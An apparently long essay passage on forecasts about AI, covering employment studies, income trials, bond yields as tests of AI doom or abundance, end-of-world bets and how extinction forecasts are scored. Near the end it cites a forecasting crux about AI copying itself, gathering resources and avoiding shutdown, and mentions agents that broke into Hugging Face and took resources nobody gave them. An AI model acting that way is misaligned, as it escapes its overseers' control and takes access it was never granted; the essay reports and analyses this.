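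*AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* (Williams, 2026) reports on a much larger sample, the computer activity of 163,638 employees. The analysis is by ActivTrak, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for monitoring employees. As AI use spread, workdays became busier, with more multitasking, but slightly shorter on average. The evidence that workdays are getting busier is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are getting longer.

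### Lost jobs

Suppose AI saves each of ten employees a tenth of their working time. Their employer could shorten everyone's week by a tenth at the same pay, or keep the old week and dismiss one of them. Total hours worked would fall by the same amount either way, but in the second case nine employees would have no more free time than before, and the dismissed employee would have free time but no wage.

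The best-known evidence that employers are cutting jobs concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers up to June 2026, and finds no widespread job losses across the economy. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

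Critics doubt that AI caused the relative decline in junior hiring. Google economists blamed higher interest rates (Fortune, 2026). *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries, points out that the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. Firms with remote staff may avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train at a distance. The timing supports this objection, since the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

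The Stanford team doesn't claim to have proved that AI is responsible. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* reports the team's warnings that the gap shrinks once they allow for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs, but firms that encouraged their staff to use chatbots had not cut these jobs any more than other firms. This counts against the view that AI is replacing beginners, although firms might have stopped hiring in anticipation of tools they hadn't yet adopted.

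Whatever the cause, the fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI has had little effect on the whole economy. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that it could explain only about 0.1 percentage point of the rise in American unemployment up to September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. They traced the fall to slower hiring, not layoffs. Graduates who can't find a first job spend their days sending applications and may depend on their parents for rent.

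### What people do with unearned money

Lottery winners already have the kind of unearned income that people would need to live permanently without work, and because the draw is random, economists can treat a lottery as an experiment.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed Swedish lottery players and found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used American tax records and found a drop of about 2.3%. Someone who won five times their annual pay would therefore earn roughly 5% less in Sweden and 11–12% less in the United States. If the whole drop came from working fewer hours, a 40-hour week would shrink by about two hours in Sweden and between four and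 five in the United States.

Most winners, then, use part of the money to work less but don't stop working. Golosov and colleagues also estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year reduces that year's earnings by about 50 cents. If that rate held for much larger sums, an American would need an unearned income of about twice their pay to stop working completely. This is a long extrapolation, but it gives a rough idea of how high a "universal high income" might have to be for people to stop working if wages stayed where they are.

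OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest recent American trial of regular payments. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group and were slightly less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else.

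An hour or two seems very little, since $12,000 a year was about 40% of the average recipient's household income. The textbook model of work and leisure predicts a drop of about nine hours for a permanent income of that size. But the recipients knew that the money would stop after three years. Someone who planned to spread the $36,000 over thirty years gained only $1,200 a year, for which the model predicts a drop of about one hour. Quitting was also risky for anyone who would need another job when the payments ended. So we can't tell from the trial whether people have little desire to stop working, or whether they would happily stop if the money were large enough and certain to continue.

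Alaska comes closer to a universal and permanent income. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Marinescu, the economist who doubts Musk's timeline, and Damon Jones found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Nobody can live on $2,000 a year, so the finding shows only that a small permanent payment doesn't lead large numbers of people to stop working.

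Lottery prizes can be large and permanent, but they go to a few people in a society where everyone else still works. The winners' friends are busy on weekdays, strangers still ask what they do for a living, and they could still earn their old wage. If everyone received such a sum, all of this would change. Free time might be more enjoyable if friends were free too, and having no job might stop being embarrassing. Both changes would lead people to work less than lottery winners do.

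If many people quit while employers still needed them, shops and hospitals would be short of staff, so wages would rise and draw some workers back. Prices would also rise, and the same income would buy less. Under full automation that correction would be much weaker, because machines could fill the vacancies and wages might be too low to attract anyone. People would also have to trust governments to keep paying them for the rest of their lives, and anyone who doubted this would have good reason to stay in work while jobs still existed.

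## Interest rates, savings and bets

People who doubted such an income would last would also have a reason to save. Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago because he believes AI could wipe out humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Musk, by contrast, thinks saving is unnecessary because he expects everyone to be rich. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he told a podcast in January 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

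In a post about new American savings accounts for children, Musk had already written that there would be "no need to save money". Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* quotes the post and reports that in 2024 he gave this kind of future an 80% chance. Both men's approach to saving fails if people still grow old and need money.

If enough people agreed with either man, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to test what investors believe about AI.

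### Why either forecast should raise interest rates

The test uses the real interest rate, which is the rate left after subtracting inflation. Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices, so the yield on these bonds, the yearly return to someone who holds them until they mature, is a direct measure of it. A standard rule in economics relates this rate to what people expect of the future. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in impatience, but it is clearer to list it separately:

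real interest rate ≈ impatience + *σ* × growth + yearly risk of extinction.

Impatience is how strongly people prefer having something now to having it later. Growth is the yearly increase in what they consume, and *σ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *σ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich. The last term is a hazard rate, the chance that everyone dies in the coming year given that they have survived so far. People who expect to be either rich or dead in ten years have little reason to lend money for that long, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

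A risk *P* over ten years corresponds to a yearly hazard of −ln(1 − *P*)/10. Hubinger's 10% therefore adds about 1 percentage point to the real interest rate, and Soares's 50% adds about 7. If *σ* is 1 and people are certain that growth will rise from 2% to 10% a year, the rate rises by 8 points.

Nobody is certain of such growth, and that uncertainty greatly reduces its effect on interest rates. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, so an extra dollar from a bond would be worth almost as little to them as if they were dead.

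| What investors expect over the next ten years | Points added to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction | About 1 |
| 10% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year | About 1 |
| 50% chance of extinction | About 7 |
| 50% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year | About 6 |
| Growth certain to jump from 2% to 10% a year | 8 |
| Growth certain to jump from 2% to 30% a year | 28 |

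We therefore couldn't infer from high rates which of the two extremes investors had in mind. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call these extremes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they have identical effects on asset prices in a standard model, because in both cases the owner of an asset has no use for what it pays.

The rule also covers only part of each forecast. A disaster that left survivors poor would probably lower rates, because people would save to prepare for it, so the test can't detect fear of such a catastrophe the way it detects fear of extinction. For the forecast about work, the test measures expected wealth, not expected leisure. People can become much richer and keep working, as they have since Keynes made his forecast.

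### What bond yields have shown

At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year American government bonds both had a real yield of 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year bond with a real yield of −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power every year for half a century. In the data that Chow and colleagues use, real rates never went above 5%.

With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and *σ* at 1, the rule gives a real interest rate of 3% without any effect from AI. Including Soares's forecast of 50% would raise that to about 10%. Investors in 2022 weren't acting on anything like his forecast.

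Hubinger's forecast is much harder to test. The actual rate was 1.4 points below the rule's prediction, a larger error than the one point that a 10% risk would add. Forecasting panels estimate even smaller risks. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, roughly what LEAP's figures imply, would add about a hundredth of a percentage point. Bond yields can therefore show that investors don't think extinction within a decade is as likely as not, but not whether they see a small risk or none.

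The yields of 2022 also date from just after ChatGPT's release. Long-term US government bonds yielded an average of about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). That figure includes compensation for inflation, so if investors expected inflation of 2% to 3%, the real yield was only about 1.25% to 2.25%. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in interest rates. The US Treasury publishes real yields every working day, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

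It is uncertain how well the rule works in practice. Chow and colleagues compared real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following ten to twenty years and found that higher yields usually came before faster growth. But the periods overlap, the records go back only a few decades, and none of these countries grew at close to 10% a year.

Almost no direct evidence exists on how the risk of extinction affects saving and investment. The closest evidence comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to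 die sooner, but they don't show how much a shared risk of extinction would affect the bond market.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates change around AI news instead. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measures how US bond yields moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

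Yields fell when new models were released, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the models had made investors expect either extreme sooner. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The change was not statistically significant around the other 13, after which forecasters expected it later.

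To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. In a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced a change in ten-year bonds as large as the real one less than 1% of the time. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability was 3.9% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the first three weeks and weak after that.

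In their simplest model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drops in that chance add up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising it between releases, investors must have started out believing the yearly chance was at least 2.9%, or about one in four over a decade. That is hard to believe given the low real yields of late 2022.

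Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone would leave the ratio of their prices the same. The ratio moved for longer-term bonds, so beliefs about doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might make wealthy shareholders richer, and wealthy people save a larger share of what they have, which pushes rates down. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. But then insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, and they found no strong pattern of this.

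Interest rates may also stay low because people who live on wages expect AI to take their jobs and so save more, even while the economy booms. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Korinek, in slides published by the Bank of England, similarly describes companies pushing rates up by investing in AI while workers push them down by saving as a precaution. If the effects of this saving are strong, low rates are poor evidence that investors don't expect rapid growth. They remain better evidence that investors don't expect extinction, though the extra saving could also offset some of the effect of that fear on rates.

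Björkegren's results are the most serious challenge to the event study itself. He examined 47 models, including 23 with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models but rose by about as much around open ones, and the effect across all 47 releases was roughly zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors can't simply have been reacting to AI becoming more powerful. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Investors may well respond to AI news, but these movements aren't evidence that they take either extreme forecast seriously.

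### Whether investors would know

Chow and colleagues interpret low interest rates to mean either that AI is unlikely to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years, or that investors are badly wrong and there is easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone. They find the first interpretation reasonable because traders usually correct prices that are so far off.

That correction works poorly for extinction. A trader who bets on higher interest rates makes money only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the winnings, so a disaster without much warning would leave the trader with nothing. People who expect extinction could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks limit how much they lend and want repayments to start at once.

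According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, people who fear AI often say that they did act on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that they got rich. Those shares pay off if AI succeeds commercially. Chow and colleagues point out that a high share price can't be evidence that investors fear extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends.

Even a sharp rise in real rates would be hard to interpret. Governments usually have to pay higher rates when they borrow more, and so do technology companies that borrow to build data centres. An analyst would have to estimate how much of the rise came from such borrowing before treating it as a sign that investors expect AI to bring catastrophe or abundance.

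Investors may also be wrong. Bond traders have no special knowledge of whether AI systems will stay under human control, and they have never had to price anything similar. Yields are still useful because they combine the decisions of many people with money at stake, but those people have a much stronger incentive to be right about growth than about extinction. Chow and colleagues wrote in early 2023 that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. That decade has not ended, so we don't yet know whether investors were right.

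### Bets on the end of the world

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract on an election result costs 30 cents, traders give that result a chance of about 30%. Prices can't show the probability of extinction this way because the winners couldn't collect. Even to someone certain that extinction is coming, the contract is worthless unless they can sell it first. Its price would stay close to zero whether the real risk was one in a million or one in two.

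Betting on Musk's forecast of a world without money has a milder version of the same problem, because the winner would have no use for the winnings.

The post *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world is still there at the deadline. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

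Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. A takeover with survivors would therefore not count as the end of the world, and neither would a world in which a few people remained and everyone else had become an uploaded mind. Caplan would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

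It is tempting to read two-to-one repayment as a 50% chance of doom, but Yudkowsky also has the use of the money for 13 years. If he could earn a real interest rate *r* on it, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + *r*)^13 = 200 × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that AI ends the world in time. At an interest rate of zero, *p* is 50%. At 2% it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is zero, because $100 would grow to $200 anyway. That is why Caplan calls the bet mainly one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%.

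Caplan (2026) reports a second bet on the same terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Doubling money in less than four years requires a real return of at least 19% a year. If other investments pay 2%, Colburn needs the chance of doom by 2030 to be about 46% or more to break even, so his bet is far more demanding than Yudkowsky's. Neither bet is much evidence of the actual risk, because the sums are small enough that someone could accept them to make a point.

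Bets like these are also hard to turn into a public market. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay years later, and requiring a deposit as security doesn't help, because the pessimist can't spend that money before the predicted end. A mortgage avoids this problem because the borrower can live in the house that secures the loan, but the bet is then an ordinary loan whose price is an interest rate.

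Caplan says he has never met anyone expecting AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as a sign that people who expect doom don't take their own view seriously. But someone who gives doom a 10% chance has a 90% chance of having to live with the debt, and heavy borrowing would be reckless even at 50%. Giving up retirement saving, as Soares did, is a more moderate way of acting on the same belief. If he is wrong, he will have less money in old age, but the choice won't have put him in debt.

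## Why neither forecast can be scored, and what can be scored instead

Caplan's bets on the end of the world have a settlement date, but nobody could settle them if the world ended. Researchers who score forecasts without money at stake face the same problem.

### A score that only survivors can calculate

Researchers usually measure a forecast's accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. One question is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so researchers average the scores over many.

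Forecasters can be scored on human extinction only once, and only if humanity survives. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If people are still alive in 2100, the expert's Brier score will be 0.0009 and the superforecaster's about 0.00001, where lower is better. The expert's estimate was about eight times the superforecaster's, yet their scores will differ by less than 0.001. Forecasts of 60% and 50% for an ordinary event that then happened would differ in score by about a hundred times as much.

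The Brier score normally rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance of an event is 10% gets the best average score by saying 10%. This fails for extinction, because a score can be recorded only if people survive, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best. A forecaster who cared only about their record would therefore say zero whatever they believed.

The forecast of permanent leisure has a different problem, because it can be proved wrong but never right. Anyone can check in 2045 whether most people still need wages, and if they do, Musk was wrong. If he had put 80% on it, he would score 0.64. But a world without wages in 2045 wouldn't prove that the leisure was permanent, since a government could cut the payments in 2050 or a war could destroy the machines. A forecaster could make the claim testable by replacing "permanent" with a fixed period, such as twenty years in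 a row. That is a weaker claim, and even if work became optional in 2035, nobody could confirm it before 2055.

### What ten years of survival would show

Survival does count against the boldest forecasts of extinction. Suppose someone can't decide between two views, one giving AI a 50% chance of killing everyone within ten years and the other giving it 0.1%. They start by putting equal weight on each. If humanity survives the ten years, the weight on the first view becomes

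(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 33%.

Survival makes the alarming forecast less credible but still plausible, because people who face a 50% risk of extinction survive half the time. The table repeats the calculation for lower forecasts, comparing each with the same 0.1% forecast.

| Forecast chance of extinction by the deadline | Brier score if humanity survives | Weight on the forecast after survival (50% before) |
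|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 47% |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 49.3% |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 49.9% |

Ten uneventful years would count noticeably against Soares's forecast and slightly against Hubinger's. Humanity's survival until 2100 would hardly count against the forecasts of either group in the tournament.

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make the best-known version of this argument in *Anthropic Shadow*, mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their example, a planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 20 such planets, ten have an eruption, and only one of those ten still has inhabitants afterward. That leaves 11 inhabited planets, one of which has traces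 of an eruption. Survivors who estimated the risk from those traces alone would put it at 1 in 11, when it is really 1 in 2. If an eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would ever find traces of one, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates of such risks from the historical record.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this neglects half of the evidence. The example shows what survivors should expect to find if they know the true risk, but they are trying to infer the risk from what they find, and their long survival is itself evidence that it is low. If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, a planet's inhabitants have about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten periods. If it is 1 in 11, they have about a 43% chance. People who have survived ten periods should therefore suspect that they live on the safer kind of planet. *Dispelling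 the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth and would have lived on if everyone here had died. She can obviously treat our survival as evidence. An Earthling who knows the same history knows only one thing more, that he is the Earthling, and he can't learn anything about volcanoes from that, so he should be able to treat our survival as evidence too. This argument is persuasive, though Thomas grants that his full analysis depends on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. If he is right, the person in the example above should move from 50% to 33% after ten years, whereas they should stay at 50% if survival isn't evidence.

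The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the decades people have lived alongside weaker AI provide very little evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses a related argument by Ryan Briggs, who pointed out that predictions of the world's end have always failed. By Thomas's reasoning, those failures are evidence, but mostly against prophets who expected gods to end the world.

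### Moving deadlines and unmet conditions

A forecaster who says "50% within ten years" in 2026, and again in 2036 and 2046, never reaches a deadline. The remedy is to record each forecast separately. A 50% risk in every decade leaves a one-in-eight chance of surviving three decades, so if humanity survives to 2056, the weight on that view in the example would fall from 50% to 11%. The forecaster could reply that superintelligence came later than expected and the danger hadn't started yet. The forecaster would then be admitting an error about the date, but this would not affect the claim about the danger.

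Small delays are weak evidence against a forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that when AI company leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in 6 to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. He also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario of runaway progress that Kokotajlo's team published in 2025. At that speed, something forecast to take ten years would take 11 to 14.

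We can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If nobody built a superintelligence for a century, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about it would remain untested. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% assumes that governments fail to respond. If governments imposed strict limits and everyone lived, MIRI could credit the limits, and its critics could say there had never been any danger.

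Musk attached no condition to his forecast, but his supporters could add one later. If machines could do all the work in 2045 and most people still needed wages, his supporters could blame governments for not paying the universal high income. Forecasters can rule out such excuses by stating their conditions in advance.

### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026, they wrote in the introduction that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

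An insurer can justify an estimate with the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such reference class exists for AI, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers have no past human extinctions to count either, but they can justify an estimate for asteroids with a physical model. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a validated model of that kind for the risk from AI, which depends on inventions and political decisions. That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

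But a good forecasting record would not show skill at estimating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. A researcher would need around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better forecaster scoring higher under the Brier score, and around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

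These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters disagree only about rare events, which make up one in a hundred of the events in the example. A researcher who asked only about rare events would need far fewer events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, their estimates would look too high, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if the estimates were right. So a researcher can find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate this one.

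Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Logarithmic scoring also gives an unlimited penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI.

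The main reply is that decisions require some estimate of the probability, even if nobody states it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this case in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He points out that people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and that stated probabilities help them see where they disagree. Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus when she wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that probabilities let others hold forecasters to account.

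A government's decision about a safety rule can imply a figure for the risk of extinction, even if the government never states one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve that risk, and the government values each of the 8.3 billion lives at stake at $1 million. If it rejects the rule as too expensive, it is acting as if the risk is below about 1 in 400,000. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that with stakes this high, the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction on the strength of a guess. They are right that the arithmetic can't be used to estimate the risk, but it does show what the government must believe for its decision to make sense.

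They make such judgements themselves. They write that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase" existential risk, and a commenter asks how they can know that if the risk is so uncertain. They also joke that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which would make the optimist's estimate around 0.015%. They sensibly advise governments to prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, but someone still has to choose the range.

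### Smaller harms and conditional forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. Forecasters can avoid some of the problems with forecasting extinction by predicting harms that people would survive and could count. Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO, the project that collects forecasts from language models, because its questions start with losses of about a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Such losses might also provide evidence about larger risks.

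Estimating the chance of extinction from smaller disasters requires knowing how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. For asteroids, that can be worked out from physics, but for AI the forecaster has to guess. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen about once a decade. A disaster that killed everyone would be about 8 million times larger, which is almost seven tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster half as likely, the chance of extinction in a decade is about 1 in 120, but if each makes it a tenth as likely, the chance is about 1 in 8 million. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, as Carlsmith fears, wouldn't fit either pattern.

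The substitute measures for permanent leisure are more reliable because they track parts of the outcome itself. Statistical offices already record working hours and the share of people's income that comes from wages. A forecaster could predict that by 2040 half of 25- to 54-year-olds in a particular country will live on more than today's median income without a job. If employment fell but other income didn't rise, the country would be moving towards joblessness rather than leisure, and the forecaster would be wrong.

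Conditional forecasts separate what people can check from what they can't. If superintelligence is clearly defined, anyone can score a forecast that it will arrive by 2036. The estimated chance that it would then kill everyone still can't be scored, but errors in that estimate are no longer mixed up with errors about timing.

However, pairs of conditional forecasts can mislead people about causes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might think an AI catastrophe more likely if governments sign a treaty to limit AI, because a frightening accident may have persuaded them to sign.

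To isolate a policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the government introduced it immediately and nothing else changed at first. The difference between that forecast and one made without the assumption estimates the policy's effect. But nobody can observe the same year both with and without the policy, so no outcome can show whether the estimate is right.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

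Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions like this because it doesn't require waiting for an outcome. The organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the others to research the question carefully can best predict their answer by doing the same research. Keynes described a similar idea in 1936, when he compared investors to people guessing which faces the other judges of a beauty contest would pick.

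Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a third group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

The method works badly if everyone settles on the same careless answer. In an example from the paper, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They win if they all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but also if they all do nothing and say zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling, they can win only by giving the careful answer.

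For extinction, though, there may be hardly any evidence to find, in which case research can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters in a new tournament could start from the published medians of the last one. Because the 2022 tournament also used reciprocal scoring, its estimates of extinction may partly reflect what participants thought others would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring but says it may add information only about the next one to five years.

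### Questions that would change minds

Forecasters can also look for a crux, a question that will be settled well before 2100 and whose answer would change their estimate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to search for cruxes about AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were experts on the subject, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why.

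They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nobody can confirm that a collapse lasted a million years, so that part of the definition has the same flaw as "permanent" leisure.

After eight weeks, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

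Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

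The groups largely agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a wider set of disasters that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Questions that can be answered by 2030 cannot settle what will happen centuries later.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, without human help. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5. The sceptics gave the event about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. If it happened, though, their estimate of catastrophe would rise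 from 0.1% to 1%. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acquired resources nobody had given them, but the question requires all three abilities.

Such a small effect is not very surprising, because if both sides expected one question to bring them together, they would already be closer. They also needed different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that harmed people in pursuit of power. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities are among the easiest things to measure, but they were poor cruxes.

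The exact percentages mean little because only 22 people took part. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred some of the concerned participants, and others came through effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. But the failure to persuade is probably not specific to this group, since the larger tournament also changed few minds.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

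By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in that tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI test results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

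By contrast, the superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends.

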